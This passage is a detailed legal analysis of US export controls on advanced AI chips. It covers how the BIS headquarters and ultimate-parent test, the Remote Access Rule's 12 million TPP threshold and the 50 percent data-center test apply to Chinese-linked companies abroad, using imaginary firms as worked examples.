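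The guidance also matters to anyone who had already sold or installed chips. BIS pointed exporters to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, in which a company reports its own violations in the hope of a smaller penalty. It also told "bona fide" data center operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice if they were otherwise complying with the EAR. BIS did not explain who counts as bona fide.

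BIS had a reasonable legal argument, since it had never announced an end to the 2023 requirement. But BIS had moved the requirement into a rule it then declined to enforce, and it took a year to explain the consequences. A seller who misread the rules in the summer of 2025 seems less blameworthy than one who ignored the test in 2024.

In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would concentrate on new rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). In November, the Remote Access Rule removed the worldwide requirement from § 742.6 but kept the headquarters test. Law firms still cite different sections for the test. Holland & Knight quote it from § 744.23(a)(3), while Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors*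 (2026) cites § 742.6(a)(6), but both agree that a license is necessary.

### What counts as a headquarters

Section 744.23, BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent", and it sets no percentage for the test. BIS's FAQs of December 2023, its guidance of May 2026 and the June follow-up all use both terms without explaining them. BIS was much more precise in the Affiliates Rule, which has separate guidelines, *Supplement No. 8 to Part 744*, on how to apply the 50 percent threshold.

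"Headquartered" presumably refers to where senior managers run the company. BIS treats being "located in" a country and having a headquarters there as separate conditions, so an office or factory is not enough. Incorporation is probably not enough either. Many large Chinese technology groups have a Cayman Islands holding company at the top but senior managers in Beijing or Shenzhen. If the place of incorporation were decisive, these groups' foreign subsidiaries would escape the test, which is hard to reconcile with its purpose, so a seller who relied on the Cayman address would be taking a serious risk.

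Suppose an American group owns a manufacturer headquartered in China, and the manufacturer owns a subsidiary in Germany. The German company's immediate parent is Chinese, but its ultimate parent is American, so on the wording of the test its chips do not need a license. Chips that the Chinese manufacturer orders for itself do need one, because its own headquarters is in China. Under the Affiliates Rule, by contrast, a listed company anywhere in the chain can pass its restrictions down.

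The test also refers to a parent *company*. If a person living in Shanghai directly owns all the shares in a Singaporean company run from Singapore, that company has no parent company, so on a literal reading the test would not apply. If the owner ran the business from Shanghai, though, BIS might well argue that its headquarters was there.

### What makes a company a parent

It is harder to decide how strong the link between parent and subsidiary has to be. The parent could be the majority owner, the largest shareholder, or whoever controls the company. The table shows whether a hypothetical data center operator headquartered in Malaysia would have a Chinese ultimate parent under each reading. Percentages refer to equity.

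| Who owns and runs the operator | Majority owner | Largest holder | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese group holds 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese group holds 60%, but a Malaysian founder has most of the votes and picks the board | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Chinese group holds 34% and picks the board; thousands of small investors hold the rest | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese group holds 40%; a Malaysian family holds 35% and picks the board under a shareholders' agreement | No | Yes | No |
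| A Malaysian fund holds 100%, but a Chinese lender appoints most of the directors | No | No | Yes |

Majority ownership is the easiest reading to apply. Section 744.23 also uses the phrase "majority-owned" in its paragraph on how BIS reviews applications. BIS presumes approval for end users headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, unless a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority stake in them. This shows that BIS was thinking about majority stakes when it wrote the section, but lawyers usually assume that different terms in a regulation, such as "majority-owned" and "ultimate parent", mean different things.

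Without any contradiction, the need for a license could depend on control, while the decision to refuse one depends partly on majority ownership. For example, a Chinese group might control a German company with 45 percent of its shares. If control is enough to make the group a parent, the German company needs a license, but BIS would presume approval because the group holds less than a majority. This arrangement is sensible, though there is no sign that BIS planned it.

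Interpreting "ultimate parent" as the largest shareholder is the weakest reading. In a company with thousands of small investors, the largest shareholder may be a pension fund that holds 6 percent of the shares and has no say in the business, and nobody would normally call that fund a parent.

Control fits the purpose of the test best, because a group that picks the board can probably decide who uses the chips. It also resembles usual accounting practice, where a parent includes in its accounts the companies it controls. But it is the hardest reading for a seller to apply.

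Mondaq recommends checking both ownership and control, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) recommends an "ultimate beneficial ownership analysis", which traces a company's shares to the people who ultimately benefit from them. This is good advice for a cautious seller, but it does not settle what the test's terms mean.

### Whether the November rule added control

The best evidence for the control reading is in § 744.24, which contains the Remote Access Rule's license requirement for foreign data centers. Note 3 to that section requires the seller to find out how the data center checks its customers. Those checks should cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country has "direct or indirect ownership or control" of a customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that this should prevent companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings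 or spinoffs".

Holland & Knight conclude that the note "appears to adopt an expansive reading of ultimate parent" that includes control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes the license requirement itself as covering customers owned or controlled by people or companies in D:5 countries. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) is closer to the regulation. It describes the requirement in terms of headquarters and ultimate parents, and treats ownership and control as matters the data center should check.

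The checks in Note 3 make more sense as a list of facts to collect before deciding whether a customer has a Chinese parent than as part of the requirement itself. The note has no minimum ownership percentage, so if it defined the covered customers, one Chinese shareholder with a handful of shares would bring in a large European company, which BIS surely did not intend.

Still, BIS would have little reason to make data centers ask about control if control could never matter, so Holland & Knight is probably right that a company can have a Chinese ultimate parent without a Chinese majority owner. It is unclear how much control is necessary, and whether a note to § 744.24 can determine the meaning of the same words in § 744.23. A seller with a borderline case can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

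### American parents

Sellers do not need the new license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. For example, an American cloud company can equip its Malaysian subsidiary without waiting for BIS to approve a license.

In return, the seller must send BIS a report every month. National Law Review (2026) gives the deadline as the first business day of the following month. According to Greenberg Traurig, each report must give:

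- every party to the transaction and its role, with the headquarters of each parent company and the ultimate parent of both the recipient and the end user
- the final destination, and any end users other than the recipient
- each product's classification, name, stock number, TPP and quantity
- the date of each shipment.

A definition of "ultimate parent" that includes control without majority ownership would catch more Chinese-controlled companies, but it would also exempt more American-controlled ones. Suppose an American fund holds 34 percent of a Singaporean data center company and picks its board. The company is exempt if control is enough, but needs a license if the parent must own a majority. Sellers cannot reasonably apply the control test to their American customers and the majority test to their Chinese ones, and the monthly reports will give BIS a written record of which test they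 used.

The exemption removes only the license requirement for those five countries. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for American-run data centers that provide too much computing power to Chinese customers.

### The United Arab Emirates

An American parent does not have the same effect in the United Arab Emirates. Law firms differ on whether the license requirement there is new. Holland & Knight lists it among the new requirements of the November rule, while Greenberg Traurig writes that the country keeps its treatment under an earlier rule.

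The earlier rule took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS moved the Emirates out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, a group of close partners, according to the Federal Register notice. That move alone would have ended, for the Emirates, the requirement that applied to chips for D:4 countries. But Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* and Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* both report that BIS kept the requirement for the Emirates, except for approved recipients.

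Baker McKenzie reports a detail that probably explains the disagreement. BIS changed the regulation to name the Emirates for less powerful chips, but for the most powerful ones it relied on comments in the rule's preamble, presumably because the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement was still in the regulations. When BIS deleted that requirement in November, it needed new wording to continue its existing policy of covering the Emirates.

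BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) lists the approved recipients. They include the country's government agencies, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries are approved: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Any other company headquartered in the United States has to apply to join the list, although it could supply its own subsidiary in Malaysia without a license. The ultimate consignee and every end user must be on the list.

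Two Emirati companies, the AI group G42 and Core42, have temporary approval. The approval ends if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 10 April 2027, according to the rule as quoted in Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). The supplement lists an expiry date of 6 April, unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so a supplier should work to the earlier date. It is not obvious what becoming a U.S. company involves. The companies might have to reincorporate in the United States, move their management there or find an American owner.

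### Chip designers

A Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. BIS tries to prevent this by looking at the designer's headquarters and ultimate parent.

Chip factories and the firms that package and test chips must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center processor. Before November 2026, they could overcome this presumption if BIS had approved the designer by name, if the designer qualified as "authorized", or if the factory or an approved packaging firm confirmed that the chip had few enough transistors.

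The Remote Access Rule removed the transistor-count option for designers located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in one of the five countries with new license requirements, and for designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of those countries. The National Law Review advises factories to check location and parent separately. A design firm in Germany with a Singaporean parent would lose the option, even if neither company had any connection with China.

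The rule also added a license requirement for sending controlled data center chips to any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorized. According to Holland & Knight, a designer can be authorized only if its headquarters is in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5. Israeli designers do not qualify, so those that BIS has not approved by name face immediate disruption.

These changes came after pressure from Congress. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, thanked BIS for its May guidance on the headquarters test but asked it to make clear that the rule on chip factories also remained in effect (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Like the confusion over the H100, this uncertainty arose because exporters could not tell which of the January 2025 rules BIS was still enforcing.

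### Model weights

For a time, BIS also controlled AI models themselves. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The AI Diffusion Rule created classification number 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the license requirement covered any recipient in any country.

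Because the license requirement was worldwide, the headquarters test mattered mainly for deciding who was exempt. The rule had a license exception for the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. A company in one of these countries could use the exception only if it and its ultimate parent were both headquartered within the group. A London laboratory with a Chinese or Indian parent would not have qualified. This was stricter than the test for chips, which a company with an Indian parent can pass.

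BIS never enforced the control on weights, and the November rule removed it, along with a related rule on weights produced abroad. No classification number now covers model weights as such, and the headquarters test does not apply to sending them abroad. A developer could apparently give the weights of a closed model to a Chinese group's subsidiary in London without the license that 4E091 would have required. Other restrictions may still apply, particularly if the recipient or its parent is on a restricted-party list.

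BIS now regulates AI models mainly through the hardware that trains and runs them. Under § 744.24, a data center customer with no Chinese owner can still trigger a license requirement by training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. However, the control applies to the data center's chips, and a developer that trains its model in the United States does not need them.

### An unlisted Chinese group in Malaysia

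Qinghe is an imaginary logistics group headquartered in Hangzhou. It is not on any US list. It owns all the shares in Qinghe Malaysia, which wants 200 Nvidia H200 processors and some ordinary American network switches for its data center near Kuala Lumpur.

Qinghe Malaysia is not a covered affiliate under the 50 percent ownership test. Its owner holds 100 percent of it but is not a listed company, so that stake does not count toward the threshold. The result will be the same if the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027.

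Under the headquarters test, the 200 processors need a license. The definition of a parent is uncertain, but Qinghe qualifies whether it means the majority owner, the largest holder or the company in control. The processors would also have needed a license in 2024 and in the summer of 2025, though a seller might have thought otherwise that summer. Since 19 November 2026, shipping them to Malaysia has itself required a license, and Qinghe Malaysia has no American parent to exempt it.

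Qinghe Malaysia can, however, buy the switches freely if they are not advanced computing items and need no license for Malaysia.

The application for the processors would probably fail, because § 744.23 sets a presumption of denial for data center chips going to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. The more generous policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026 covered H200s bound for China and Macau. Qinghe may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for its offices in Hangzhou than for its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

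Now suppose Qinghe sells 55 percent of the subsidiary to several Malaysian pension funds but keeps the right to appoint the board. Qinghe Malaysia still has a Chinese parent under the control reading, but not under the majority reading. The processors need a license either way because they are going to Malaysia, so the definition of "ultimate parent" affects only how BIS reviews the application. If the subsidiary were in Germany, where no countrywide license requirement applies, the definition would determine whether the seller had to apply at all.

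## Counting computing power against a parent

A seller that traces a data center's customer to a Chinese ultimate parent must still work out how much computing power the customer gets. The Remote Access Rule's threshold of 12 million TPP and BIS's separate test of who uses more than half of a data center both require adding up chips, and it is not always clear which customers' chips to count together.

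### Total processing performance

BIS calculates the TPP of a chip as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. The formula multiplies by 2 because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so without this factor a chip could score higher just by using less precise arithmetic.

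An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it does about half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is nearly the same. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a, and the H100 has more than three times that.

The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual figures. A server with eight H100s has 126,656.

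TPP does not account for memory, which matters to users. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same TPP. TPP also measures speed rather than work done, so a customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend has access to as much TPP as one that rents them for a year. The Remote Access Rule's threshold does not appear to have a minimum rental period.

### Allowances and caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

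BIS had already tried to ration computing power by TPP in the AI Diffusion Rule. Some of that rule's limits applied to whole corporate groups, but others apparently did not.

The smallest limit was an annual allowance. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips (1,699 H100s) per calendar year without a license. The limit applied to shipments from all sellers combined. Companies located in Macau or a D:5 country, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there, could not use the allowance.

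A customer might have been able to get more than one allowance by setting up subsidiaries. The preamble gives the allowance to each "individual ultimate consignee", defined as the entity that owns the chips, and does not mention adding parents or subsidiaries. On that wording, a group with five subsidiaries could have received 134.5 million TPP a year, or about 8,500 H100s. BIS might have treated a subsidiary set up only to get another allowance as evasion. But it could also have applied the allowance to the whole group, as it did in another exception in the same rule. That exception, for companies that make or store chips, defined a firm to include its parent, its subsidiaries and "other subsidiaries of the same parent".

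The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted parents and subsidiaries together when it limited where its largest approved data center companies could place their AI computing power. These companies had to have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of 18 allies. They could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside those 19 countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. Companies headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of it in the United States. The BIS *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* measured these shares against the chips owned by the company "and all its subsidiary and parent entities".

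If an American group had 100,000 H100s, including 20,000 owned by its cloud subsidiary, a 7% cap would have let the subsidiary place up to 7,000 chips in India if the whole group was counted, but only 1,400 if the subsidiary was counted alone. Group counting made the percentage caps looser because the parent's chips at home increased the total. It makes a fixed limit, such as 26.9 million TPP, tighter.

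Other approved companies had a fixed allocation for each country where they operated. It started at 633 million TPP, or about 40,000 H100s, and was due to reach 5.064 billion in 2027. Everyone else in a country shared a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says that an approved company's new chips would not count toward the country's total. BIS set the larger allocations "per-company", again without mentioning affiliates. However, it had to approve each company first and could have turned down a second subsidiary of the same group.

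### The 12 million threshold

The Remote Access Rule replaced these allowances with a test based on who uses the computing power. The 12 million threshold, in the new § 744.24, applies to the aggregate TPP that a foreign data center provides, or will provide, "to or for" companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country ("covered customers" below). It applies only if the exporter knows that the chips are going to such a data center, and knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that they are. No license exceptions are available, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

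The National Law Review calculates how many chips it takes to pass the threshold. The table's last column applies the same TPP figures to the old annual allowance.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Most chips within 26.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1,699 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1,285 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 747 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 498 |

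The threshold applies to the computing power a data center rents to covered customers, not to its total computing power. A site with 100,000 H100s and no covered customers is below the threshold, but renting 758 of those chips to one Beijing company would put it above. Once a site is above the threshold, the license requirement applies to all advanced chips going there. If the operator orders 50 more H100s for a local hospital, its supplier needs a license for those too.

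WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much without a license. That comparison has limited value because the old allowance covered chips that a customer owned and was not open to Chinese-owned companies. The allocation of 633 million TPP is a better comparison. In January 2025, BIS described such allocations as about a year behind what a company would need to train the most advanced models. The new threshold is less than 2 percent of that allocation and less than 0.3 percent of the one planned for the end of 2026.

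A Chinese laboratory just below the threshold therefore could not train a leading model in any reasonable time. BIS may have set the threshold low because it also wants to limit running advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. A low threshold also makes it harder to spread a large project over many data centers. Because the threshold is fixed, the rule will cover smaller and smaller installations as chips improve.

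A company that stays below 12 million TPP may still need a license. BIS can notify it that particular items require one because of the risk that they will end up in a data center above the threshold.

As the National Law Review notes, § 744.24 does not cover data centers in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips. The headquarters test excludes them for the same reason. A Chinese company can apparently still rent 5,000 H100s in a U.S. data center without triggering § 744.24, but it could not rent them from a data center in Japan unless the chips' supplier had a license.

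### Linked data centers

An operator could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two sites. BIS therefore counts access across "linked data centers" as well as within a single data center. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers separate data centers whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole".

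For example, an operator might rent 400 H100s in Osaka and another 400 in Tokyo to the same Chinese company. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the threshold applies, but if they run independently, neither site reaches it.

The definition depends on how the sites work together, not on who owns them. Two data centers with different owners could count as linked if they pool their capacity. Conversely, one company could own ten unconnected sites and rent 700 H100s at each to the same Chinese customer. The total would be about 111 million TPP, but no single site would exceed the threshold. The customer would struggle to train one large model on chips split this way, but it could run copies of a finished model at every site.

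The boundary is imprecise. An internet connection presumably does not make data centers a unified whole, since nearly all of them have one, but many cloud companies also move work between sites automatically. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power for covered customers separate from the rest. In *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the definition to be technically difficult to apply and advises companies to document their method.

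### Access through another customer

A covered company does not have to rent the chips itself. According to the rule's preamble, as Holland & Knight quotes it, a data center can also provide computing power "for" such a company by giving access to another customer that:

- trains models for the company
- takes part in training models for it
- provides models to it.

The third case could cover a lot of ordinary business. A French developer might rent 5,000 H100s, or 79 million TPP, to run a chatbot that it sells to hundreds of companies, one of them in Shanghai. The data center is far above the threshold if all the developer's chips count, but the figure may be tiny if only the capacity that serves the Shanghai company counts. The quoted wording gives no method for dividing the total.

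The narrower count seems more sensible, because otherwise one small Chinese client could trigger a license requirement for a whole European data center. But it would require the developer to measure each client's use and share the results with the data center. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that operators may have to amend their contracts to get this kind of information.

### Chips already installed

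Section 744.24 also applies to chips that have already arrived. If a data center starts using its chips for a purpose the section restricts, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, even if nobody moves the chips. The operator then needs a license, whether or not it helped import them. Jones Day notes that suppliers must warn their customers about this.

A change in ownership could have the same effect. If a Chinese group buys a German company that rents 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt, the German company then has a Chinese ultimate parent. The data center is now providing 15.8 million TPP to a covered customer and would apparently need a license to continue, even though the customer's activities haven't changed.

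Under a separate provision of the rule, data centers that were providing a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies before 19 November 2026 must obtain a license within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and points out that applying by then is not enough.

BIS did not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026) considers it reasonable to expect that the term includes anything above 12 million TPP, but a smaller amount might also qualify. The penalty is also vague, since data centers that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify the prohibition that these licenses would lift. An operator that continues without a license might therefore be breaking the law, or might only be risking its future supply of chips.

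### Recommender systems

The license requirement in § 744.24 does not apply to computing power for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system may only rank, filter or suggest. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify.

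The exclusion is less clear when a customer uses computing power for both recommender systems and other work. A Chinese retailer might use 700 H100s for recommendations and another 100 for a chatbot. Holland & Knight describes the exclusion as covering computing power that a data center provides exclusively for recommender systems, so only the chatbot's 1.6 million TPP would count. WilmerHale describes it as applying when the data center provides computing power only for a recommender system. On that reading, the retailer would lose the exclusion because of the chatbot, and all 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP, would count.

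### More than half of a data center

BIS bases its other test on the words "for an entity" in the headquarters test of § 744.23. It reads those words to include chips for a data center whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is a covered customer. A customer is the exclusive or primary user if it uses more than 50 percent of the data center's total computing power.

Because this test measures a share, it can cover sites far below 12 million TPP. A Chinese company that rents 60 chips in a data center with 100 H100s has access to less than 1 million TPP, but it is the primary user. A company that rents 10,000 chips in a data center with 100,000 has access to 158 million TPP but only a tenth of the site, so only § 744.24 applies.

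The share also depends on how many chips the operator runs for other customers. If the smaller data center adds 20 chips for them, the Chinese company's share falls to exactly 50 percent and the company is no longer the primary user, though it has as much computing power as before.

The difference between the two sections could affect an application. BIS reviews § 744.24 applications case by case, but § 744.23 has a presumption of denial for data center chips going to companies with a Chinese parent. If BIS applies that presumption to remote users too, the operator of a site already above 12 million TPP still has a reason to keep any one Chinese customer below half. The recommender exclusion may not help, because it is in § 744.24, so a Chinese video company that uses most of a data center to rank videos could still be a primary user under § 744.23.

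### Three customers with 300 chips each

A data center in Japan has 3,000 H100s, totaling 47.5 million TPP. Three customers with Chinese ultimate parents rent 300 chips each. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, and together they have about 14.2 million, or 30 percent of the site's total.

None of the three is a primary user under § 744.23, even if BIS adds their computing power together. Under § 744.24, the answer depends on whether BIS counts their computing power separately or together, and the rule does not clearly settle this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reaches the same conclusion. BIS defined aggregate TPP as a sum over chips, but the definition does not specify whose chips to include.

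The wording supports counting computing power either for each company separately or for several together. In the preamble, BIS describes the new control as covering access "to or for an entity", but it uses the plural "companies" when it explains later changes of use. Law firms' summaries also differ. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as computing power for "a" company from a restricted country, while WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive.

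There is a reasonable case for counting unrelated customers separately. If BIS is worried about one company training or running a powerful model, three unrelated firms with 4.7 million TPP each are not much of a threat. BIS could also have required aggregation explicitly, as it did in the Affiliates Rule, which counts listed owners' stakes "individually or in aggregate".

However, the 12 million figure describes what the data center provides, not what any one customer receives, which slightly favors counting the customers together. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator would count them together and treat this data center as above the threshold.

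Suppose the three customers are subsidiaries of one group in Shanghai. The threshold does not expressly combine affiliates. The location of the ultimate parent determines whether a customer is covered, but BIS did not repeat the AI Diffusion Rule's language about counting a company together with its parents and subsidiaries. The word "for" may still have the same effect. If the subsidiaries are training a model for their parent, the data center is providing all 14.2 million TPP for one company, and a license is required on either reading.

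| The three customers | If each company counts separately | If all covered customers count together |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated companies | 4.7 million each, no license | 14.2 million, license |
| Subsidiaries of one group with separate businesses | 4.7 million each, probably no license | 14.2 million, license |
| Subsidiaries working on a model for their parent | 14.2 million for the parent, license | 14.2 million, license |

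The middle row is the least certain. Each subsidiary is a separate legal person with its own use for the chips, so a strict reader would not add their chips together. But a group could then avoid the threshold by giving each subsidiary its own contract, and BIS would be unlikely to accept that.

A shared parent could also affect the 50 percent test. If the data center had only 1,700 chips, each customer would use about 18 percent and the three together 53 percent. No customer would be a primary user on its own, but a parent that all three were working for might be.

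### Whether the 50 percent test was already the law

BIS presents the 50 percent test as an explanation of the 2023 rule, which it says "is not, and has never been limited" to chips that a Chinese company receives or uses on site. Chips in data centers built mainly for Chinese tenants since 2023 could therefore have been exported illegally. BIS tells companies that have violated the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

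The text of the 2023 rule gives BIS some support, because "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity". A data center built to order for a single Chinese tenant is, in an ordinary sense, for that tenant. Nearly two years before the Remote Access Rule, BIS described the 2023 requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule's preamble as covering activities "on behalf of" companies from these countries.

However, the 2023 text did not mention remote users or 50 percent, and its example was a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad, not a Chinese customer of another company's cloud. The industry could also rely on BIS's advice about rented computing, which Legal 500 dates to January 2009 and BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data centers "significant but contestable", and the National Law Review mocks them at length.

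The old advice and the new reading are compatible because the advice covered what a cloud company sends to its users, while the 2023 rule covers the earlier shipment of chips to the data center and whom that shipment is for. This is a fair defense of the words "for an entity", but it doesn't explain how a seller in 2024 could have known that the threshold was 50 percent. American courts are generally reluctant to uphold penalties when an agency has not given fair notice of what its rule requires. BIS would therefore have a stronger case against the supplier of a data center whose only tenant was Chinese than against the supplier of one where a Chinese company used 55 percent of the computing power.

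### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. WilmerHale has doubts about BIS's authority because the Remote Access Rule also appears to regulate a service, the provision of computing power by companies outside the United States.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had backed, by a large majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. It is awkward for BIS to have asked for a power that it now claims to have had since 2018, but the bill does not prove that BIS lacked that power, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm what an agency can already do.

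BIS avoids part of the problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental contract. Its case is strongest for new shipments, because it has long required licenses for goods going to particular end uses. The case is weaker for chips already installed abroad, where the only change may be who logs in. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that such a change can create a new authorization requirement. BIS has to call the change a transfer even though the chips stay in the same building with the same operator.

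The 90-day deadline is the hardest part to justify, because it covers data centers where neither the chips nor their use has changed. This may be why BIS threatened to restrict future exports, since it can refuse to license an operator's next shipment without proving that the existing service is illegal.

The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal regulations, so a court may not decide the issue until BIS tries to penalize someone. Most operators will probably apply for a license or give up their Chinese customers before then, because they need BIS's permission to buy more chips.

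## Voting power and control below majority ownership

A Chinese company can decide who uses a data center's chips without owning most of the company that runs it. The Chinese company might hold shares with extra votes, a right to choose the directors, or a contract that gives it the final say over customers. BIS's tests don't deal clearly with such arrangements, since the Affiliates Rule counts only ownership and the headquarters test does not define "ultimate parent". Other American, British and European laws do cover control, but their thresholds vary widely.

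### Shares with extra votes

Many technology companies have dual-class shares, with one class carrying more votes per share than the other. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13 percent of Meta's equity but had about 61 percent of the votes, because most of his shares carried ten votes each.

Suppose Lanhai, the imaginary AI company in Shanghai, is on the Entity List and holds 30 of the 100 shares in an Irish data center company. Each of Lanhai's shares carries ten votes, and each of the other 70 carries one. Lanhai has 300 of the 370 votes, or 81 percent, so it can outvote the other shareholders combined and choose the board, even though it receives only 30 percent of any dividend.

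If an investor holds a fraction e of the equity, and its shares carry k votes each while everyone else's carry one, its fraction of the votes is:

v = ke / (ke + 1 − e)

If an investor's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the investor has a majority of the votes once it holds more than one eleventh of the equity, or about 9.1 percent. A 50 percent equity test misses investors who hold a majority of the votes this way with between 9.1 and 50 percent of the equity.

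An equity test can also cover a company that the listed owner does not control. If Lanhai held half the equity in one-vote shares and an Irish founder held the other half in ten-vote shares, Lanhai would have about 9 percent of the votes. The company would still be a covered affiliate if the Affiliates Rule returned.

A large minority shareholder may not need extra votes to control a company, because many small investors never vote. If Lanhai held 30 ordinary shares and the owners of only 25 other shares voted at a meeting, Lanhai would cast 30 of the 55 votes, a majority.

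### Board rights and vetoes

Shareholders can agree in advance who will choose the directors, regardless of how a vote would otherwise turn out. Early investors often ask for the right to appoint directors. This right is usually set out in a private agreement or the company's articles, so the share register does not show it.

A veto is weaker because its holder can block a decision but cannot order one. Governments sometimes hold a "golden share", a special share that carries vetoes or other rights out of proportion to its value. In June 2025 the US government took one in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The government can block certain plant closures and relocation of the headquarters, among other things, but it has no ordinary stake in the business. Chinese state funds have taken stakes of about 1 percent in units of several internet companies.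 At a ByteDance subsidiary, the stake came with one of three board seats.

It is hard to say when a veto amounts to control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Its regulations list "a special share" among the means of control but exclude some ordinary protections for minority investors (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). For example, an investor can block changes to the rights attached to its own class of shares without controlling the company.

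### Contracts in place of shares

Chinese law bars or limits foreign investment in some industries, including many internet services. Alibaba and other companies have still raised money abroad using variable interest entities (VIEs). A VIE is, roughly, a company that another company controls through contracts instead of voting shares.

In the usual arrangement, Chinese citizens, often the founders, own the operating company that holds the Chinese licenses. Foreign investors buy shares in a Cayman Islands company, and its Chinese subsidiary signs a set of contracts with the operating company and its owners:

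- A service agreement moves the operating company's profits to the subsidiary.
- A power of attorney lets the subsidiary cast the owners' votes.
- A pledge over the shares discourages the owners from breaking the agreement.
- An option lets the subsidiary buy the shares, often for a nominal price, when the law allows it.

The Cayman company includes the operating company's results in the group accounts but holds none of its equity, so the Affiliates Rule would not extend to the operating company if BIS listed the Cayman company. If BIS instead listed a founder who was the registered owner of half the operating company's shares, the rule would cover the operating company, even though the founder had signed away the votes and the profits.

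This makes little difference for chips going to China, since they need a license anyway. It would matter more if a Chinese group used similar contracts to run a data center company in Ireland through a local owner.

### Control in other American export rules

BIS already has a detailed control test in a different part of the EAR. The antiboycott rules restrict American companies from joining foreign boycotts that the US government does not support, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel. The rules also bind foreign companies that an American company has "controlled in fact", meaning that it can set their general policies or run their daily operations. Under BIS's *Restrictive Trade Practices or Boycotts*, the agency presumes control if the American company meets any one of six conditions:

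- It holds more than 50 percent of the voting securities.
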